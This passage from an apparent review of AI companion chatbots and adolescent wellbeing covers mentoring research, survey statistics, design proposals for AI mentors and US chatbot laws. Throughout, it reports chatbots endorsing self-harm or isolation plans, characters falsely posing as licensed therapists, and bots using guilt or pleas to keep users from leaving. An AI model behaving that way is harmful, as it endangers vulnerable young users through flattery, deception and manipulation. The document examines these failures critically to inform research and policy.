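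*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier ones when a simulated adolescent states suicidal thoughts directly. They still have more difficulty with indirect statements and with conversations that become worrying gradually. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, 44% of replies to a fictional 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm contained harmful content.

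*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents said so more often. The figure is hard to interpret because it is higher than the 12% of US adolescents who told Pew that they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some respondents may have interpreted encouragement broadly, or have been testing or joking with the chatbot. Even a small fraction of 14.7% of US adolescents would be many people.

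### Characters that other users make

Chatbots could also spread harmful norms from one young person to another. On role-play apps, users can create characters for others to talk to. A teenager who admires shoplifting or extreme dieting could write a character that praises it, and a stranger of the same age might spend hours talking to that character. This resembles peer contagion more than ordinary sycophancy does, because another young person chose what the character approves of.

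Clark's test included two role-play characters on Character.AI that falsely presented themselves as licensed therapists. One endorsed three of the six ideas. The app required users to say they were 18 or over, but both characters kept talking after the supposed user gave a much younger age. Neither character was designed to promote anything harmful, and two characters are too few to show how common such problems are.

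Online groups could add the approval of real peers to that of a chatbot. If a boy posts a conversation in which a character praised him for hurting himself, and other members admire it, he has a reason to seek out another such conversation. *Peer Contagion in Child and Adolescent Social and Emotional Development* (Dishion and Tipsord, 2011) concludes that adult supervision and structure protect young people from peer contagion, and that those whom peers have rejected are easier to influence. Private chats and unmoderated forums have little supervision or structure. Online approval could plausibly influence some isolated adolescents, but this is a prediction from research on face-to-face groups.

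### Lawsuits and reported deaths

Families and others have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves or other people. Several of the suits, including the one over the 14-year-old Character.AI user, are about suicide. A complaint gives only one side's account. Saved conversations can show what a chatbot wrote, but not whether the user would have come to harm without it. A company can reasonably point out that someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot may already have been suicidal.

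*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* describes a 2026 review of 36 cases from news reports, in which chatbots had often validated users' harmful beliefs. Severe outcomes, including deaths, were disproportionately common among the adolescents. But journalists are more likely to report a teenager's death than less serious harm, and they rarely hear about users whom a chatbot talked out of doing something harmful. The cases are good evidence that chatbots approve of dangerous ideas outside researchers' tests, but they can't show how often this leads to harm.

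## Which young people gain and which are harmed

News reports of deaths concern a small minority of users, and trials mostly report averages, which can hide benefit to some adolescents and harm to others. Neither shows whom an AI companion is likely to help or harm. Mentoring researchers have tried for decades to find out which young people benefit and which are harmed. They have found some differences, but there is no good evidence that the most isolated children gain the most.

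### Why subgroup results often fail to replicate

Suppose a chatbot has the same effect on everyone. Researchers compare its effect on boys and girls, younger and older users, more and less lonely users, and so on for ten unrelated characteristics. If they accept any difference that chance would produce only one time in 20, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one appears, they will probably report it, and the next trial probably won't find it.

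Real differences between groups are also easy to miss. The difference between the effects in two halves of a trial is about twice as uncertain as the average effect, because each half has fewer people and both estimates contain errors. In the Big Brothers Big Sisters school-based trial, which had 1,139 children, the effects in two equal halves would have to differ by about 0.23 SD to be statistically significant, according to a rough calculation that ignores adjustments for starting scores. Mentoring's average effect is only about 0.2 SD. If mentoring helped one half by 0.3 SD and the other by 0.1 SD, a trial of this size would miss the difference more often than not.

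A related mistake is to treat a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another as proof that the effects differ. An effect of 0.25 SD among lonely children might be significant while an effect of 0.20 SD among the rest is not, even though the two are almost the same size.

### Which mentees gain most

In *The Impact of School-Based Mentoring on Youths With Different Relational Profiles*, Schwartz, Rhodes and colleagues (2011) sorted the children in that school-based trial, who were about 11 on average, into three groups by how good their relationships were before it began. Children with satisfactory but not especially strong relationships gained more from mentoring than children whose relationships were very good or very poor.

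The sorting used answers from before the lottery, so chance still decided who got a mentor within each group. This makes the evidence better than a comparison of long and short matches. But the groups were smaller than the halves in the calculation above, so the pattern could easily be a fluke.

If the pattern is real, a plausible explanation is that children with very good relationships have less to gain, and those with very poor ones may not come to trust a volunteer within a single school year.

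*The Role of Risk* (Herrera, DuBois and Grossman, 2013) found less variation in how much young people benefited. The study followed more than 1,300 young people in mentoring programs in Washington State, only some of whom were randomly assigned. It distinguished personal difficulties, such as behavior problems, from difficult surroundings, such as poverty. Young people with different kinds and levels of risk benefited by similar amounts, and the clearest benefit was a reduction in depressive symptoms. This is encouraging, since abused adolescents in the 1990s trial tended to lose their mentors sooner.

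The meta-analyses support a third answer. In 2011 DuBois and colleagues found larger effects in programs whose participants already had behavior problems or lived in difficult circumstances. Programs with a higher proportion of boys also had larger effects, and Raposa and colleagues found the same in 2019. But these analyses mostly compare programs rather than children within a program. A program for boys in trouble may also train its mentors better, and its participants have more room to improve.

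In DuBois's earlier meta-analysis, from 2002, results for young people with personal vulnerabilities varied widely with program quality, and poorly run programs could make them worse off. This risk matters more for chatbots, since most of them have no human supervisor.

None of these analyses looked separately at children who had almost nobody to talk to. A child with poor relationships is not necessarily isolated, because he may fight with his parents every day and still have people around him. The mentoring evidence therefore does not show whether the most isolated children gain the most, the least or nothing at all, though Schwartz and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt that children with greater needs always benefit more.

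### Compensation and accumulation

Two hypotheses differ on who gains most from AI companions. Under the compensation hypothesis, people with the least human support gain most, because the chatbot provides something they lack. Under the accumulation hypothesis, people with good support gain most, because they can use what the chatbot gives them in their other relationships.

Suppose two 15-year-olds each use a chatbot to plan an apology. One is a girl who has quarreled with her best friend, and her apology repairs the friendship. The other is a boy who is upset about a friend who stopped speaking to him a year ago, and he has nobody else to practice on. The girl gains more if the benefit comes from the apology, but the boy probably gains more if it comes from having a chatbot to talk to that evening.

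Compensation involves two claims, that isolated people turn to chatbots more and that they benefit more when they do. The first has fairly good support from Common Sense Media's survey of children aged 9 to 17 and from Folk and Dunn's surveys of adults. The second is much harder to establish.

### Disclosure and human ties

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 under a different title) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. About 42% of them were aged 18 to 25. Respondents reported how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters, which is close to a direct measure of isolation.

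People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the gap was larger among those more willing to share personal matters with chatbots. It was more than twice as large at one standard deviation above average willingness as at the average, and it disappeared at one standard deviation below.

This result is less certain than it looks. When the researchers identified companionship use from participants' own descriptions of their relationships with chatbots, disclosure made no significant difference to the gap. The survey also measured everything at once, so participants may have disclosed more because they were already distressed. In the conversations some participants donated, 61% of the most personal messages were about emotional distress, 18% about suicidal thoughts and 17.5% about substance use. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up of Character.AI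 users, how much people had disclosed at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

The survey also tested compensation, the idea that companionship helps isolated people most. If it did, the gap between companionship users and others should have been smaller, or reversed, among people with few ties. The estimated gap was slightly larger among them, but the difference was close to zero.

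*The Rise of AI Companions* also reports a test that appears to rule out any difference larger than 0.10, but this is hard to reconcile with its 95% interval of −0.14 to 0.28. The other measure of companionship gave an estimate of 0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.15. The data therefore don't support compensation, but they can't exclude a modest effect in either direction.

A different result in the same survey fits compensation better. Having more human ties was less strongly associated with well-being among people who used chatbots intensively, which the researchers take as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human relationships. But in their model, intensive use was also associated with higher well-being, and more strongly for people with fewer ties. The association is 0.25 − 0.11 × ties, where ties are measured in SDs from the average, so it is 0.36 for someone one SD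 below the average and 0.14 for someone one SD above it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports nearly the opposite, that intensive chatbot use by people with small social networks was correlated with poor well-being. These users did tend to have lower well-being than people with large networks, but according to the survey's model, they had higher well-being than people with equally small networks who used chatbots less. The headline also goes beyond the evidence, because a survey taken once can't show that anyone's loneliness got worse.

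This does not mean that isolated people should use chatbots more, because "intensity" covers more than time spent. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the published version, lists the questions used to measure it, and only one is about time. Others are about whether people are proud to use chatbots, would be sorry to lose them, or have several they feel comfortable discussing private matters with. People who are generally happier may be more likely to say they are proud of something they do.

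### Students with strong and weak support

The best direct evidence for accumulation comes from *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026), which surveyed the same 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times in one semester. The students were 17 to 24 years old, averaging 19, and all used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Doubao or DeepSeek. They rated how supported they felt by AI, for example whether they felt cared for when using it, and separately rated their support from family, friends and others.

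Among students with strong human support, those who felt more supported by AI in the second survey tended to be less lonely in the third, about eight weeks later. Among students with weak human support, the link was not significant. Hu also tested directly whether the groups differed, because one significant and one nonsignificant result don't establish a difference.

Hu suggests that students with good human support may use a chatbot to sort out their feelings and prepare to ask someone for help. That fits the mentoring model, in which part of the benefit comes through other people. But the study did not measure what students did with the chatbot's support. Students who tend to see others as supportive may also see chatbots that way, and the same tendency may make them less lonely. Adjusting for earlier loneliness and depression reduces this problem but does not remove it.

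Feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations in the next survey, and more anxious students tended to become lonelier. Feeling supported was therefore associated with less loneliness directly but more loneliness indirectly, through social anxiety. The link with anxiety may exist because easy conversations with a chatbot make conversations with people seem harder, or because students who were becoming socially anxious valued the chatbot more.

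Hu's results may look more certain than they are. Hu recruited whole classes, and classmates share teachers and friends, so 1,200 students from the same classes provide less information than 1,200 unrelated students. The analysis could not correct for this because Hu had no record of who was in which class.

Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The average depression score was almost identical in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), with a similar spread, yet the share of students above the cutoff for moderate symptoms rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. Either share would be high for ordinary students. Hu's result is a reason to take accumulation seriously, but not to assume it is true until another study finds the same pattern.

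### Who prefers a chatbot that acts like a friend

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, studied younger adolescents than the two surveys did, recruiting 284 in the US aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. The adolescents and parents read two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose ideas for a school project had been ignored by their group. In the "relational" version, the chatbot sounded like a friend, telling the student that it cared and was always there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings and gave similar advice in a more detached tone.

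About one adolescent in ten did not want to chat with either chatbot. Of the rest, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one, and the others liked both equally. Parents were more cautious, but 53% still chose the relational chatbot for their child, compared with 29% for the transparent one.

The adolescents also rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
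|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study probably found the chatbot somewhat more helpful when it used the friendlier style, though the difference in closeness was about twice as large. Kim and colleagues conclude that the style made the chatbot seem closer but not more helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. This conclusion is doubtful because the difference in helpfulness (0.41 points) was larger than the difference in trust (0.31), which was significant. The nonsignificant result comes from a model that also adjusted for background characteristics. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of the two helpfulness averages would be clearly significant.

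The experiment also changed two things at once. The transparent chatbot was honest about having no feelings, but it was also stiffer, citing what research shows and what many students feel. The adolescents may have disliked the stiffness more than the honesty. Kim and colleagues did not test a warm chatbot that was equally open about being a machine.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 versus 51.9 on a scale with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10). They also reported more stress and anxiety. Their peer relationships were weaker than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. They felt somewhat more isolated, but the differences between individual groups could have been due to chance. Depression did not differ significantly.

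These findings support the claim that a chatbot acting like a friend appeals more to adolescents with weaker relationships. But only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent version, and those who preferred the relational one had fairly ordinary scores on average, so "vulnerable" may be too strong a word for them. The adolescents also only read the conversations, and a preference formed in a 15-minute survey does not show who would benefit from months of using a chatbot or come to depend on it.

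Feeling close to a chatbot may do little for loneliness. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 US and UK adults who used AI socially into five groups, from mostly practical users to people with an intimate bond. The participants were 19 to 76 years old and averaged 38. Those with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected in their relationship with the AI, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness.

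People could also form a deep bond without believing that the AI had feelings, so a reminder that it has none may not prevent attachment. Schwartz and colleagues grouped children by their relationships before mentoring began, but Sahandi and Banks grouped people by their current relationship with the AI, so their groups describe different kinds of users and can't show which people an AI companion would help.

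### Isolated groups that may benefit

The most hopeful evidence for compensation comes from the college students in China who became less lonely while using Replika. PsyPost reports that they were all severely lonely at the start, that their social anxiety also fell, and that the comparison group received standard psychological support. Most participants in the trials that found no lasting benefit were probably less lonely to begin with, which could partly explain why the results differ.

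But Hu found that students who felt more supported by AI later became more socially anxious. Both results could be right if Replika helped students who were already getting attention from a study, while students in everyday life used chatbots to avoid people. The results could also differ because the Replika study compared two groups who received different kinds of help, while Hu compared students who valued AI support to different degrees.

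The case that AI companions help autistic adolescents rests more on plausibility than on trials. Those who find facial expressions and fast group conversations tiring may find it easier to write to a patient chatbot, and Hu cites research that treats companion chatbots as an accessible form of support for lonely autistic users. Kim and colleagues' main results held after they adjusted for autism diagnosis, but their sample included only 15 adolescents with that diagnosis, too few to show whether autistic adolescents respond differently.

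*Messages in a Digital Bottle* (Liu and Fu, 2026) argues that chatbots affect loneliness differently in adolescents who are anxious or depressed, neurodivergent, or immigrants. Liu wrote the first draft at 16, after moving from China to the UK. The paper draws on her experience and earlier research, and does not report a trial.

The reason for a young person's isolation may matter more than how isolated they are. A girl who has just arrived in a new country may have nobody to talk to because she isn't yet fluent in the language, and a chatbot could help her practice for conversations she wants to have. A boy in her class may have just as few friends because he is afraid of what people think of him. A chatbot could help him practice too, but it could also make it easier for him to avoid people. A study that measured isolation only by number of friends would put them in the same group.

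## Design requirements for AI mentors that work without human guidance

An AI mentor with no human supervisor would have to do some of what match support does in a mentoring program. The ways mentors and chatbots help or harm suggest seven requirements for such a system. Each requirement is labeled "strong" if randomized experiments tested the feature or something close to it, "suggestive" if the evidence is indirect, and "untested" if only a plausible argument supports it. Even the strong evidence comes from adults, mostly after a single conversation, so nobody has shown that any of these features protects adolescents over months.

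Ellie, a hypothetical 14-year-old, stopped seeing her two closest friends, Jess and Priya, after a quarrel in the spring. She now talks to a chatbot from eight until eleven every night, while her mother thinks she is doing homework.

### Steering the user toward people she knows

In Rhodes's model, mentors help partly by improving the mentee's other relationships, so an AI mentor should direct its user toward particular people and activities. The evidence for this is suggestive. Flourish, which suggested things to do with other people, may have made US undergraduates slightly less lonely, but even human mentors did not detectably increase the support their mentees got from friends. So just telling Ellie to "reach out to someone" will probably achieve little.

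If Ellie mentions that Jess still sits next to her in art, the system could offer to help her write Jess a message about their project, then ask the next day how it went. Gill recommends small steps like this, such as texting a classmate or booking a club session. But the system should first find out why the two stopped talking. If Jess had been bullying her, the art club or an aunt would be a better suggestion. The system should also suggest only clubs that exist, so the company needs accurate local information.

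### Limits on use and easy exits

Long evenings with a chatbot can leave less time for people, which is the reason to limit use. The evidence from two trials is suggestive. French adults who had a daily personal conversation with an AI spent less time with friends and family, and US adults who gave up AI saw people slightly more. Neither trial tested limits that respond to signs of dependence.

The time Ellie spends on the app is a poor sign of dependence by itself, because a girl writing a novel with a chatbot's help might use it just as long. Ellie's use is more worrying if she has tried to cut down and failed, turns down invitations, or opens the app whenever she feels bad. If several of these signs appear, the system could tell her what it has detected, agree with her on an earlier finishing time, and shorten the sessions by 15 minutes a week.

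Gill suggests quiet hours on school nights and argues that chatbots should be able to recognize dependence and withdrawal, since companies already train them to recognize suicidal thoughts. The comparison may be optimistic, because a suicidal thought can appear in one sentence, while a girl who is withdrawing from her friends may stop mentioning them. Ellie could also get around the quiet hours by opening a rival app at ten o'clock.

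There is strong support for a rule that chatbots should not use pleas, guilt or teasing hints to delay a goodbye. An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues showed that these tactics can keep adults chatting after they have said goodbye, and users lose nothing if chatbots avoid them. When a user writes that she is going to bed, the system should wish her good night, stop, and not send her a notification at midnight.

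### Disagreement, and honesty about being a machine

An AI mentor should disagree when a user plans to harm herself or someone else. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned adults to an affirming or a disapproving chatbot, which provides strong evidence that disagreement affects people's judgments and intentions just after a conversation. No one has tested whether it changes what adolescents do.

Suppose Ellie decides to spend the summer in her room, talking only to the chatbot. Nine of the ten chatbots in Clark's test endorsed a similar plan. The system should instead reply that this will probably make her feel worse, ask what has made people so tiring, and suggest something smaller, such as a weekend away from her group chat. The parents and experts Yu and colleagues interviewed preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals, which could feel like rejection.

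Users may tolerate more questioning than companies assume. The Decision Lab's *Redesigning Mentorship in the Age of AI* describes a Taiwanese study in which a chatbot prompted university students to plan, monitor and evaluate their own work. These students persisted more than those in traditional settings. But coursework is much less painful than a quarrel with a friend, so the result may not carry over.

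The system should also be plain about what it is. If Ellie asks whether it missed her, it should answer that it is a computer program and doesn't miss anyone, and then ask about her day. This honesty is untested as a protection against dependence, because the honest chatbot in Kim and colleagues' study of adolescents was also stiffer than the other one. The better argument for honesty is that Ellie needs accurate information to decide whom to confide in, including who else may read what she writes.

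### Memory, changes and endings

An AI mentor should warn users before it changes, remember what matters to them, and plan for the relationship to end. The evidence for this is suggestive. Users of online forums reacted worst when a company took away a companion or a kind of conversation, and in one experiment a warning reduced people's feeling of loss.

A system with memory can ask Ellie on Thursday whether she sat with Jess on Wednesday. If the company plans to replace the underlying model, it should give her several weeks' notice, explain what will change and let her save her conversations. Once she is seeing friends again, the system could suggest talking every other evening, then once a week, and then having a last conversation about what she has achieved. Mentoring programs try to end matches in a similar way. A company has little reason to build such an ending because, as Gill points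 out, its revenue depends on keeping people in the service.

### Screening for risk and handing over to a person

Without program staff calling regularly, an AI mentor would need to ask about sleep, mood and self-harm from time to time, look for patterns over weeks, and bring in a person when something is seriously wrong. Mentoring programs that monitored their work more closely had larger effects, which suggests that regular checks may help. No trial appears to have studied adolescents whom a chatbot referred to a person.

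If Ellie writes that everyone would be better off without her, the system should ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide. If she is, it should alert her mother and keep talking with Ellie until a trained counselor joins. If it only gave her a phone number, she would have to make the call herself.

An AI mentor can't work entirely without people, because someone has to be on duty at eleven at night, but it may not need many. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 adolescents use a service and 1% are at serious risk in a given week. If screening catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 900 correct alerts and 4,950 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking them takes 975 hours a week, or about 24 full-time staff. A mentoring program needs far more staff per user than this service, which would have one for roughly 4,000 users. But about 85% of the alerts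 would be false, so a person should check them before anyone phones a parent.

### Where the requirements conflict

Ellie tells the system that she has been scratching her arms until they bleed, and begs it not to tell her mother. No adult will know unless the system tells her mother, but if it does, Ellie may stop confiding in it or move to an app that keeps her secret.

In Yu and colleagues' interviews, parents wanted alerts about sensitive topics such as sex, drugs and bullying, while the experts wanted alerts only in a crisis. The experts have the better case, because broad alerts can do harm. Some parents worried about chatbots that contradict their family's beliefs about sexual identity, and an alert could reveal to such parents that their daughter had asked a chatbot whether she might be gay. Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that heavy surveillance damages adolescents' trust.

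A workable rule would be for the system to alert a parent only to serious danger, including self-harm, and to explain this to Ellie before she confides anything. For lesser problems, it could help her tell an adult herself. If the danger comes from a parent, it should alert someone else, such as a school counselor.

Warmth conflicts with preventing dependence because a caring manner gives adults more relief from loneliness but also makes them more attached. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the moderately friendly chatbot produced the strongest attachment, so moderate friendliness is not a safe compromise. Perhaps the system could be warm about Ellie's life without claiming to feel affection. For example, it could praise her for texting Jess but never write that it loves its evenings with her. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce attachment and still relieve loneliness as well.

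Memory conflicts with privacy, and Gill wants it off unless the user opts in. But without memory the system can't follow up on Jess or detect that Ellie has been getting worse for five weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory mostly made no difference to attachment over four weeks, so removing it might lose those benefits and do little to prevent dependence.

Time limits need an exception for emergencies. If a user writes, as her time runs out, that she is afraid of what she might do, the system must not log her off. She could then learn to write this whenever she wants more time, but she has less reason to do so if the exception brings in a human counselor instead of extending the chat.

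### AI alone, people on call, or a human mentor

The Decision Lab distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, the AI is the only mentor. In the second, the AI leads and people step in when it flags a problem. In the third, which Rhodes calls "human at the helm", a human mentor leads and the AI assists.

If the AI works alone, Ellie's safety depends entirely on its judgment. People on call would help her in a crisis, but they might never hear about it if she quietly gave up her friends.

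The closest data on supervised AI with adolescents come from Carla, a WhatsApp tutor from Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. Carla asks young people how a friend might have felt or what they could do differently. Trained facilitators reviewed the conversations and discussed them with participants, which is more supervision than having people on call. The Decision Lab reports that participants aged 13 to 17 scored higher on empathy afterward. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so the gain could have come from the facilitators, from growing older, or from learning which answers sounded empathetic.

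The magazine LearningWell describes MentorPRO, an app Rhodes built for the third arrangement. Mentees fill in a short weekly survey, so their mentor can see who is struggling. The AI summarizes earlier conversations and local services for the mentor, and offers brief training drawn from an 800-page manual Rhodes compiled. If a mentor leaves, the next one can read the record, so the mentee doesn't have to start over.

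With this arrangement, Ellie's mentor would see on Sunday that her week had been bad, read a page about broken friendships, and take her to the art club on Thursday. Rhodes argues that AI companions deprive young people of practice in asking for help and handling conflict. Wake Forest University's *When Young People Turn to AI for Support Instead of Real People* quotes a passage about college students in which Rhodes warns that chatbots may compete with close relationships.

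LearningWell reports that more than 50 partnerships use MentorPRO, that 92% of mentees chose to download and use the app, and that 87% said its resources had helped them reach their goals, but it reports no trial. The 87% figure is weak evidence that the app works, because men from the failed Cambridge-Somerville program also said that their counselors had helped them.

Two earlier findings count against parts of Rhodes's case. Rhodes considers friendship-based mentoring inadequate for today's young people, but ordinary volunteers produced substantial benefits in the newer Big Brothers Big Sisters trial. MentorPRO asks mentees for their priorities at the first interaction, but in 2006 Rhodes and colleagues described interviews showing that matches often failed when mentors pushed goals from the start. The app may avoid that problem by letting mentees choose the goals.

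Rhodes's arrangement still has the best indirect support, because randomized trials have tested human mentors, though none has tested this AI assistance. But it requires a mentor, and Ellie has none. LearningWell cites MENTOR's estimate that one in three young people grow up without one. For many isolated adolescents, the realistic choice is between an AI with people on call and an AI alone, and the first is clearly safer.

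### What companies and laws require

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, while OpenAI, according to Gill, chose to make a separate version of ChatGPT for 13- to 18-year-olds. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are also trying to influence state rules and want them to exempt some of their key products.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI and show a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. Ellie's sessions last about three hours, so she would see the reminder only as she was logging off, or miss it if she stopped five minutes early.

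In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stronger law, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after a California teenager who died by suicide. It requires default time limits, restricts memory, and makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures against outputs that foster reliance and isolation, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. A June draft set the default limits at one hour per conversation and two hours a day, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

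That draft also required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of serious harm. In the version that passed, the notice covers credible threats of imminent self-harm and self-harm the company knows has happened. The company would tell Ellie's mother about the scratching but not about the lost friends. This version is closer to what Yu and colleagues' experts wanted.

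New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, instead bans 12 features for minors. It applies to general chatbots as well as companions, which makes sense given how young people use ChatGPT.

| Requirement | SB 243 | Adam's Law | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer toward people | Nothing | Measures against outputs that promote isolation | No encouraging isolation |
| Limit use | Reminder every three hours | Default time limits | Nothing |
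| No pleas or guilt | Nothing | Measures against emotional manipulation | No emotional appeals |
| Disagree with harmful plans | Procedure for suicide and self-harm content | Measures against excessive flattery and self-harm content | No flattery, no endorsing self-harm or drug abuse |
| State what it is | Yes | Adds to SB 243 | No claims to be human or have emotions |
| Memory, notice and ending | Nothing | Memory restricted by default | No use of personal information from earlier sessions |
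| Screening and handover | Crisis referral | Crisis referral and notice to parents | No unprompted questions about emotions |

None of these laws requires a planned ending or notice before a companion changes. Adam's Law and New York's law target chatbots that encourage isolation, but neither requires a chatbot to help the user become less isolated.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) would make several of the seven requirements hard to meet. The law bars a chatbot from using personal information that a minor gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session, so the system couldn't ask Ellie about yesterday's plan with Jess. It also couldn't ask, unprompted, whether she had been feeling hopeless. It would have to present disagreement as information because the law bans personal opinions. The law also bars a chatbot from implying that it has a personal or professional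 relationship with a minor, so one that called itself Ellie's mentor would probably break the law.

Lawmakers had reasons for these bans. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. But the law's wording is vague, and violations can cost up to $25,000 each, so a cautious company may drop helpful features along with harmful ones. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The state's attorney general can issue rules that may clarify some of the wording.

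The federal GUARD Act goes further. It would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026) and reported it to the full Senate on May 11 (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026). It had not become law by late October, when Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

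Other federal bills compete with it. The House passed its own child safety package in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four different measures and that several senators called the House package "toothless". The SAFE KIDS Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), specifically addresses children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support.

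Most of the rules so far therefore come from US states. LaCasse counts 12 states that had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. California has also imposed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s, according to CalMatters. Italy relied on data protection law when it acted against Replika in 2023.

### Whether reminders, breaks and age checks work

No trial appears to have tested whether any of these three protects adolescents who use AI companions. Reminders that a chatbot is not human correct a mistake that Ellie probably isn't making. The nearest evidence on breaks is the trial in which US adults gave up AI for two weeks, but giving up AI is very different from seeing a suggestion to pause, which Ellie can dismiss with one tap.

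Default time limits would probably do more, because only a parent can change them. A two-hour limit would end Ellie's chats at ten instead of eleven, if the company knew her age and she didn't switch to another app. We don't know whether she would spend the extra hour with people, sleeping or watching videos.

Clark's test of Character.AI showed that asking users their age isn't enough. New York will not let companies rely on a user's claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. California will use an age-bracket signal created by a 2025 law. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) considers age verification an ineffective idea carried over from social media and prefers parental controls.

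But parental controls only work if a parent knows about the app and uses the controls, and Ellie's mother doesn't know about the app. Adolescents may also resent being controlled. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star, though children who are happy with such an app have little reason to review it.

### Barring minors or making access safer

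The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, wants AI companions banned for minors. Its *Why AI Companions Are Risky* argues that companions pretend to care, keep users talking for hours, and make them put off asking for real help during the years when they are learning how relationships work. Trthe evidence from trials gives some support for a ban, because companions have shown little or no lasting benefit for loneliness, and most adolescents would probably lose little without them. If the harm takes years to appear, as it may have in the Cambridge-Somerville study, waiting for proof would expose many more adolescents to it.

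Gill argues for safer access instead of a ban, which could take away the only thing some adolescents have to talk to. In a UK survey that Gill cites, a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. A ban would also discourage companies from building products that teach skills and lead users back to people. Age is a crude measure of risk too, because some 16-year-olds have plenty of support and some 19-year-olds have just left home and have none.

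Others object that broad rules would take away more than companionship. Civil liberties and privacy groups have criticized the GUARD Act as too broadly worded, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Mullin (2026) objects to another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Sepe (2026) argues in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that New York should have protected only children under 13, to avoid restricting teenagers' access to information. Sepe's employer represents technology companies that would have to comply. An age limit of 13 would also leave out Ellie and most of the adolescents who use chatbots for support.

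If a ban covered only apps sold as companions, Ellie could have the same conversations with a general chatbot. Extending it to every chatbot that can hold a personal conversation would also take away her homework help. The evidence supports banning particular features, such as pleas to stay and professions of love, better than it supports banning either kind of product.

Gill's own proposal falls between a ban and open access. Companies would have to show that a companion does no net harm to young people's development, especially that of vulnerable boys, before offering it widely. The requirement would work only if regulators could tell a good test from a bad one.

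## How to test an AI mentor for benefit and harm

A regulator can't determine from existing studies whether an AI mentor does net harm to adolescents, because most followed adults for a few weeks. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials, which found short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks. A better test would randomly assign isolated adolescents to an AI mentor or an alternative, then follow them for years. But the company would probably replace the model being tested long before the results came in.

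### Simulated users

Evaluators can test the system on simulated adolescents before any real ones try it. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play adolescents aged 13 to 17 in 106 situations that clinicians wrote. When the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for instance, the researchers could copy the conversation and have the simulated adolescent agree in one copy and refuse in the other. A second AI model scored the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

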